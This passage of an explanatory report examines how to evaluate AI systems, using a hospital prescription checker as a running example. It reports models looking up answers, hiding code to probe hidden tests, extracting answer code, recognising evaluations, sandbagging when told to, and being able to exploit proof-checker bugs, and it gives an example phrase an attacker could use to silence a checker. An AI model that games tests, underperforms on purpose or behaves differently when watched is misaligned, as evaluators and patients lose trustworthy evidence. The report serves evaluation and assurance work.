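Models can also look up the answers. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding company Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than 63%, which suggests that the model could often solve the tasks whose answers it had copied.

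Errors in FrontierMath probably made models look weaker than they were. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version but ranked in a similar order. The old scores were therefore adequate for comparing models, but they would have been poor evidence that models could not yet do research-level mathematics, because some failures were due to errors in the problems.

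### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same test harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

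METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which were already few. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

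METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion may well be right, but because METR's own measurement failed, it relies partly on the developer's figures.

The cheating itself would be useful information for a hospital, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a test may also exploit one in the ordering software, for instance by marking a required check as complete without doing it.

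### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It causes the most trouble for tests of conduct, such as checking whether an agent changes a dose without approval, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that this awareness could undermine the value of evidence from such tests.

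Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by asking it to sort transcripts into tests and real use. In an experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans 0.92 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Researchers can also search a model's reasoning trace for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of awareness in its internal activity.

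Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Transformer reports that the rate then rose, with Astra mentioning evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of conversational turns, and that in another 6.5% only its internal activity suggested awareness. Someone who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the turns with clear signs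 of awareness. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

Suppose a hospital tests an agent on 1,000 simulated orders, and the agent never changes a dose without approval. If the agent recognised 16% of the orders as tests, the other 840 runs may resemble real use, but if it recognised 95%, only 50 runs may. This calculation requires the true recognition rate, which nobody knows. It also assumes that the orders the agent took for real gave it as much incentive to change a dose without approval as the ones it recognised as tests.

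Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested has a modest effect on its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in its Opus 4.6 model and repeated its tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding of modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic also suggested that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model might be just as suspicious, and behave just as well, with real users.

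Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran real deployment tasks through its testing software, and models could not reliably tell these runs from the original records. The models could still recognise the institute's invented safety scenarios to some extent. This is a serious limitation because testers often have to invent the situations that matter most for safety.

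### Turning a score into assurance evidence

A developer who wants a benchmark score to support an assurance claim should first decide on the claim, the test conditions and the pass mark. ARC Prize published twelve scores for Astra, from 17.5% to 99.9%, and labelled the conditions of each. A company that chose among them afterwards could report whichever suited its argument. The prescription company should therefore set its limit on dangerous misses, the model version, the harness and the number of attempts before it sees any results. It also has to decide how many orders to test, which is a statistical question.

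The tasks should be new to the model. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built a version of a hacking test from material dated June to August 2026 because Astra might have seen older software vulnerabilities in training. The prescription company could likewise use orders written after the model's training ended, from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

Someone also needs to validate the grader, checking passes as well as failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that a model often failed, so it could readily find tests that reject correct work but was likely to miss tests that accept bad work. For 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the label the engineers chose most often was weak tests that let incomplete work pass. The automated pipeline gave that label to only 4.1% of tasks. Pharmacists should re-examine a random sample of the orders the checker passed,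 including orders marked safe in the answer key.

Finally, the developer should publish failures and corrections. Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's scores on a web-research benchmark from 86.81% to 86.57% after it found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still answered eight of the 11 correctly. The correction is small, but it shows how much the leaks had affected the score. In another case, Anthropic withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios because its Haiku 4.5 model had clearly recognised the tests, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. It was reasonable not to trust those results, but publishing them with a warning would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

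In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposes that US agencies demand much of this when they buy AI. Suppliers would use public, standardised tests to show which constraints they had checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor runs a company in this field, so he may benefit from such a rule. Public tests conflict with the need for unseen tasks, since published questions can end up in training data. Konrad and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which evaluators publish the harness, the scoring rules and the types of failure but keep sensitive test items private.

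### Verification Coverage

Even a very good test result does not tell a hospital who will notice if the checker gets worse next year. Konrad and colleagues therefore propose that developers report "Verification Coverage" next to capability scores. It applies to one use of a system in one domain and has six components:

| Component | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | The share of real queries within the declared scope |
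| Verifier Strength | A check on each output, and evidence that the checkers can keep up with the model |
| Monitoring Maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release |
| Accountability Clarity | A named party responsible for the deployment |
| Contestability | A documented route of appeal, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation Readiness | Preset triggers for withdrawal and a named person to decide |

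Each component $v_i$ scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The result is the lowest of the six scores, $\min_i v_i$, so a deployment that scores 0 on any component is not authorised. If the prescription company had everything except a monitoring plan, an average would give it 0.83, while the minimum rule gives it 0. The rule stops a supplier from making up for a missing safeguard with a better test score. Passing only makes a deployment eligible for consideration, and an institution still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

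Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on a real deployment. Konrad and colleagues say it is not a validated universal score, and they apply it only to an illustrative table of five existing regimes, including medicine, credit and criminal justice. The table uses "high", "medium" and "low" instead of 1 and 0, with no general rule for converting them. Every regime has at least one "low", so if "low" counts as zero, all five fail under the minimum rule. Medicine, which is weak on monitoring, then gets the same result as criminal justice, which is weak on four components. The full profile shows this difference, which is a good reason to publish it.

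The binary scores also depend on decisions the proposal leaves to assessors. Domain Coverage is a fraction, but the proposal sets no cut-off for passing. If a fifth of a hospital's orders were for children and the checker's claim covered only adults, two assessors could reasonably give different scores. A useful trial would compare assessors' scores for the same deployments and check whether those that passed had fewer serious failures. The proposal also sets no limit on errors, so it could supplement a claim about dangerous misses but could not replace one.

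### What demonstrations can prove

A vendor's best run is poor evidence that a system is reliable, but it can be excellent evidence that the system is able to do a task. One genuine success refutes the claim that a model cannot do the task, however many failures came before it. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness, so it was wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that the model could not play the game.

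This matters most for dangerous abilities. If a developer tells a regulator that its model cannot turn a known software flaw into a working attack, one working attack disproves the claim. Low scores are much weaker evidence for it, because the harness may have held the model back or the model may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to. Testers looking for dangerous abilities should therefore give the model good tools and remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra's hacking skills.

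Outside critics can also produce demonstrations with few resources, since they need no large sample and often no access to the model's internals. OpenAI's contamination audit relied on demonstrations. Once a model had recited a fix word for word, nobody could claim that it had never seen the answer. However, observers must rule out cheating and hidden human help. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that they should inspect how the model succeeded as well as whether it did.

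The prescription company could use this by making some absolute claims alongside its claim about rates. For example, it could claim that its checker never passes a tenfold overdose of certain high-risk drugs. A single pharmacist could prove that claim wrong with one order, whereas one dangerous miss does not refute "at most one in 10,000".

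## Statistical testing: how many trials a reliability claim needs

To support its claim of at most one dangerous miss in 10,000 orders, the prescription company needs a test that a worse checker would probably fail. In the simplest version, the checker must process a fixed number of orders without a dangerous miss.

### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose the checker makes a dangerous miss on each order with probability $p$, independently of the other orders. The chance that it completes $n$ orders without one is $(1-p)^n$. A test at confidence level $1-a$ must keep this chance at or below $a$ for a checker exactly at the limit. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(1-p)$ is negative, gives

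$$n \ge \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. For 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05 and $\ln a$ is about −3, so the company needs roughly $3/p$ orders. With a limit of one miss in 10,000, that is about 30,000 orders.

The 95% confidence level means that a checker at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, and a worse checker less often. A checker that passed does not necessarily have a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

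A longer test can allow some misses. The last column below is for the case where the pharmacists who grade the test overlook a fifth of the checker's dangerous misses.

| Misses recorded | Orders needed with perfect grading | Orders needed if graders overlook a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37,400 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 59,300 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 78,700 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 131,400 |

In the earlier example, the company found two misses in 40,000 orders. That rate, one in 20,000, is well within the limit, but a checker whose true miss rate was exactly at the limit would still miss two or fewer in 40,000 orders 24% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim with only about 76% confidence.

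The company has to choose its row before the test starts. If it plans for 30,000 orders, sees one miss and then extends the test to 47,400, a checker whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A short test is also likely to fail good products. A checker that misses one order in 20,000 has half the miss rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 orders without a miss. If the company instead tests 105,100 orders and allows five misses, the same checker passes about 57% of the time.

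Grading takes most of the time. A computer can run 30,000 orders quickly, but pharmacists who spend two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours. The company could save time by testing only dangerous orders. If one order in 200 is dangerous, the company's limit is equivalent to missing 2% of the dangerous ones, and testing 149 of them without a miss would be enough. But the company would have to know how common dangerous orders are, and its sample would have to resemble the ones doctors will write. Hospital incident files would be a poor source, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

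### One failure in a billion hours

By the same bound, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of testing on one copy. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered ways to avoid this much testing and concluded that none worked.

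The obvious way to shorten a reliability test is to run many copies at once. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. A single copy would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but manufacturers of such expensive systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

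Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

The third is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, a voter takes the majority answer, and each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish independence at that level without the test the argument was meant to avoid. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Their joint failure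 rate is 1,000 times what independence predicts, but a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. In an experiment Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence allows. Rabanser and colleagues note that language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways, so a hospital that used two of them to check each other would have the same problem.

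Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion about a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

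$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So the chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is only 50%. If we count orders instead of hours, a checker that has checked 30,000 orders without a miss has a 75% chance of checking another 10,000 without one. Its chance of checking a hospital's 500,000 orders for a year without a miss is under 6%.

An assessor who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable can end up much more confident than one who doesn't, but most of that confidence comes from the initial belief rather than the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the assessor wants even odds that the system will run a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

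None of this rules out testing the prescription company's much looser limit. IEC 61508, a widely used functional-safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, but rarely enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for this situation, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then draws the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any complete set of beliefs consistent with them.

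Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review a basic case. Before testing, an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The requirement is a looser limit $b$. In the worst case, the favourable belief all sits at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate it allows, and the rest sits just above $b$, where an unacceptable system is most likely to survive the test. After $n$ independent orders without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the checker meets the limit is then

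$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the limit is one miss in 10,000 orders and the goal is one in 100,000. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the checker meets the goal needs about 8,300 orders without a miss to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs about 32,700.

The saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify. A company might point to its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier products, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92% for ten products. But the new product has to resemble the old ones, and retraining can change a model in ways nobody intended. The company would also have to know that the earlier versions met the goal of one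 in 100,000, and showing that with 95% confidence would have taken about 300,000 orders per version.

For conventional software, prior confidence comes from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that with such confidence, $n$ hours without failure can support a prediction of about $10n$ more. Deployment can therefore be gradual. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year's experience supports the next year's flying. They report that the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. They accept his point that early users bear more risk, but consider that risk tolerable if the assurance was adequate from the start.

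This reply to the 1993 papers helps least with language models. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a model's internal workings well enough, and would place simpler, well-understood components around it as guards. The prescription company could, for instance, add a conventional program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. An assessor could have strong prior confidence in that program, but it would catch only some of the model's errors.

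An assessment that is conservative for one reliability claim may not be conservative for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that the most pessimistic beliefs depend on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. For example, the beliefs that give the lowest confidence in a failure rate differ from those that give the lowest chance of surviving the next 10,000 orders. The result is also conservative only if the tests are independent or the model allows for their dependence.

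### What breaks the bound for AI

**Correlated failures.** One unusual drug name may cause the checker to pass the same dangerous order for a whole ward. Salako and Zhao model this by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. If a miss follows another miss with probability $r$, the average cluster contains $1/(1-r)$ misses, and a failure-free test has to be about $1/(1-r)$ times as long. When $r$ is 0.9, the company needs 300,000 orders instead of 30,000.

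Salako and Zhao found that assuming that trials are independent is sometimes harmless. But in some scenarios a test with no failures justified less confidence than a test with a few, plausibly because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas an unbroken run of successes is compatible with it. An assessor who began with too little confidence could even become less confident as successes accumulated.

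The bound assumes that the test orders were drawn at random from those the checker will process in use. Suppose 5% of next year's orders come from a new cancer unit that did not contribute to the test, and the checker misses one in 500 of them. Those orders alone would produce one miss per 10,000 orders overall, which is the most the claim allows.

The problem is worse for general-purpose agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may meet websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands to sample from. There is also no agreed definition of failure, since an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. They treat their measurements as a starting point until researchers can define both the demands and failure.

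**Adversarial users.** Testing estimates what share of ordinary inputs cause a failure, but an attacker needs to find only one such input and can then reuse it. Suppose writing "dose confirmed by pharmacy" in the notes silences the checker's warnings. A random sample of 30,000 orders may never include that phrase, but someone diverting opioids could enter it every day. The company can report how much effort skilled attackers put in and what they found, but the failure bound does not cover deliberate attacks.

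**Model updates.** Littlewood and Strigini observed that a fix can introduce a new fault and make the software worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The hospital with 500,000 orders a year would need about 22 days to reach 30,000 orders, so a model that changed every two weeks would never complete a test of that length on live orders.

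Rerunning the old test is much cheaper, because pharmacists have already labelled the orders. But the test works only if the company did not use those orders to make the update. If it trained the new version on the old one's misses, a perfect score might show only that the update fixed those particular errors. An independent assessor who kept the orders secret could reuse them more often, although each result that reached the company would reveal a little about them.

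### Repeated runs and rephrased tasks

A test can also run the same order several times. Rabanser and colleagues repeated tasks in this way to measure how consistent agents were. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. The other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks contained errors.

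Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also used another model to paraphrase each instruction five ways, including typing errors and abbreviations, and compared accuracy with and without the changes. In separate runs, they made software tools fail 20% of the time or return data in a different format.

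No model produced highly consistent outcomes on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when only the task's wording changed.

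Five runs can reveal inconsistency but are far too few to establish reliability. Five successes in five runs show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's success rate on that task is above 55%. Showing a rate above 95% would take 59 successes in a row. With so few runs, the consistency score also tends to be too high. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs per task its average score would be 0.2, because some results are lopsided by chance. The low scores that Rabanser and colleagues found are therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

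### Calibration and how researchers score it

If an agent can't always be right, it would help to know which of its answers to doubt. The usual measure of how well its stated confidence is calibrated, called expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each group with the share $\bar y_b$ that were correct. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

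$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b-\bar c_b|$$

Suppose the checker gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right. It gives another 200 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is five percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.04.

A perfectly calibrated checker can still give no useful warning of errors. If it is right 84% of the time and reports 84% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error is zero, but a pharmacist can't tell which verdicts to check. Researchers also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, guessing scores 0.5, perfect separation scores 1, and the checker in the first example scores 0.68.

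The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first example scores about 0.12. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models had improved, by a modest amount.

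Discrimination improved less: on GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. On τ-bench it generally improved, but discarding the answers in which agents had least confidence helped most of them no more than discarding answers at random. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 benefited, and only modestly. Reasoning models were more reliable overall than other models, but on GAIA their stated confidence was not significantly more informative.

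The τ-bench results are rough because they rest on only 26 tasks. Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident, because a correct answer may be marked wrong. Removing the 24 faulty tasks improved calibration for almost all agents.

A good calibration score is weak evidence about how often very rare errors occur. If the checker assigns 99.99% confidence to its "pass" verdicts and 99.9% of them are right, its calibration error is below 0.001, an excellent score, but it is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies.

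### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's scores into a guarantee without assuming that the model is calibrated. Instead of one answer it returns a set of answers, and it makes the set large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 99%. The most common version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that the developer did not use in training.
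2. Give each case a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set then contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$.

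A guarantee that averages over all orders would be nearly worthless for the prescription checker, because if one order in 200 is dangerous, a system that calls every order safe is right 99.5% of the time. The company should calibrate on dangerous orders alone. With 999 of them and an error rate of 1%, it would take the score in position 990 as the threshold and warn whenever "dangerous" belongs to the set. The checker would then catch at least 99% of dangerous orders on average, so it would miss about one dangerous order in every 20,000 orders of all kinds. The method does not limit false alarms, so the hospital would have to measure those separately.

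The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn, so the error rate may be higher with the sample it actually drew. Suppose the company wants an error rate of one in 10,000 and uses 9,999 cases, the smallest number that allows this, with the highest score as the threshold. There is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above one in 10,000. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company needs about 30,000 independent cases. The formula is the same as for failure-free testing, because both calculate the chance that $n$ cases include none of the worst ones.

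Exchangeability also fails in most of the situations that invalidate the failure bound. Orders from the new cancer unit may score differently from those in the calibration sample, and an attacker will choose orders that score badly. Statisticians can reweight the sample to correct for a change in the mix of patients, but they need to know how the mix has changed, and the sample must include some patients similar to the new ones. After a model update, the company has to score the calibration cases again and set a new threshold. It can reuse the cases as long as it did not train the new version on them.

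## Formal proof and machine-checked answers

Testing shows the prescription company how its checker performs on orders like those in the sample. A proof can cover every order that meets its assumptions, including orders nobody thought to test. Mathematicians now check proofs with software called a proof assistant. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, most recent AI mathematics relies on Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software.

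### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone states the claim in Lean's formal language: `∀ a b : ℕ, Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)`. Every symbol has an exact definition. For instance, `Even a` means that some number added to itself gives `a`.
2. A person, a language model or a search program supplies a proof. Here, if $a = m+m$ and $b = n+n$, then $a+b = (m+n)+(m+n)$.
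3. Lean fills in the routine steps and expands the proof until each step applies a rule of logic, an axiom or a result it has already checked.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.

The kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. A language model may have guessed, copied or tried to cheat, but a correct kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but need not trust the prover. They should also look for `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model on one benchmark because they relied on this placeholder.

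Formal proof meets the demands for falsifiability and auditability better than any other evidence about an AI system's output. If someone claims that a file proves a statement and the kernel rejects the file, the claim is false, and anyone with a computer can run the check. When OpenAI published ten formal proofs in August 2026, Taylor pointed out that anyone could download and verify them in minutes.

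The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it because of an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the error within an hour of receiving a report. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug, fixed six days earlier, that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that can find such bugs could also exploit them, so the checker's soundness matters more than before.

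Running several separately written checkers reduces the risk but does not remove it. The checkers are unlikely to share a bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in an outside checker, as Lean's developers acknowledge.

The largest trial of this method came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within about a day, using several checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms,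 and an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the exported proof byte for byte. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the proof is extremely likely to be correct but that no human understands it yet.

### What Lean has and has not checked at OpenAI

The evidence for OpenAI's mathematical results varies considerably. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, presents results from an internal version of Astra on problems from sphere packing to cryptography. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten formal proofs contain no placeholders.

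*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) records that the repository specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July fixes. This is not evidence that the proofs exploit either bug, and anyone can rerun them on a corrected version. Lean also does not check who had an idea first, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

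On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's description, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

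Outside checking since then has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one that Lean had verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking agent Liu helped develop, found mistakes in each of 11 preprints. Because of Liu's involvement, these findings need independent confirmation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs without Lean verification, some of which he thinks will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

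OpenAI has released even less about its largest claim since then. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, exists as rigorous mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Outsiders currently cannot check whether the proof is right.

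### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

In September OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. The paper argues that a smooth flow can develop an infinite value in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. The prize problem on these equations also has a version without that force. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the code and finds that they do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. The Lean proof of that estimate also uses a different argument.

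Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much simpler claim, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They asked ChatGPT to translate a written proof into Lean. The proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it, confirming the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

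They do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on Lean to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check any step from the paper separately before reusing it.

### The specification gap

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The difference between the proved statement and the intended one is called the specification gap. It matters more in a hospital than in pure mathematics because people rarely write medical rules with exact definitions.

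Suppose the hospital has a rule that no adult may receive more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. An engineer writes a simple program to enforce it and states the rule for each order $o$ as

$$\text{pass}(o) \rightarrow \text{dose}(o)\times\text{timesPerDay}(o)\le 4000\ \text{mg}$$

The program multiplies the dose in milligrams by the number of doses per day and warns if the result is above 4,000. Lean accepts a proof that the program always follows this formula. One doctor then orders 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day, and another orders the same patient a combined painkiller with the same amount of paracetamol per dose, on the same schedule. Each order is exactly at the limit, so the program passes both, and the patient gets 8,000 mg a day, which can damage the liver.

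The program has no bug relative to its specification. The hospital's rule was about patients, but the formula is about orders. A better formula adds up the paracetamol in all the active orders $A(q)$ for a patient $q$:

$$\sum_{o\in A(q)}\text{dose}(o)\times\text{timesPerDay}(o)\le 4000\ \text{mg}$$

Even this leaves out tablets the patient brought from home, and small or frail patients may need a lower limit. Someone who knows the ward has to notice such omissions.

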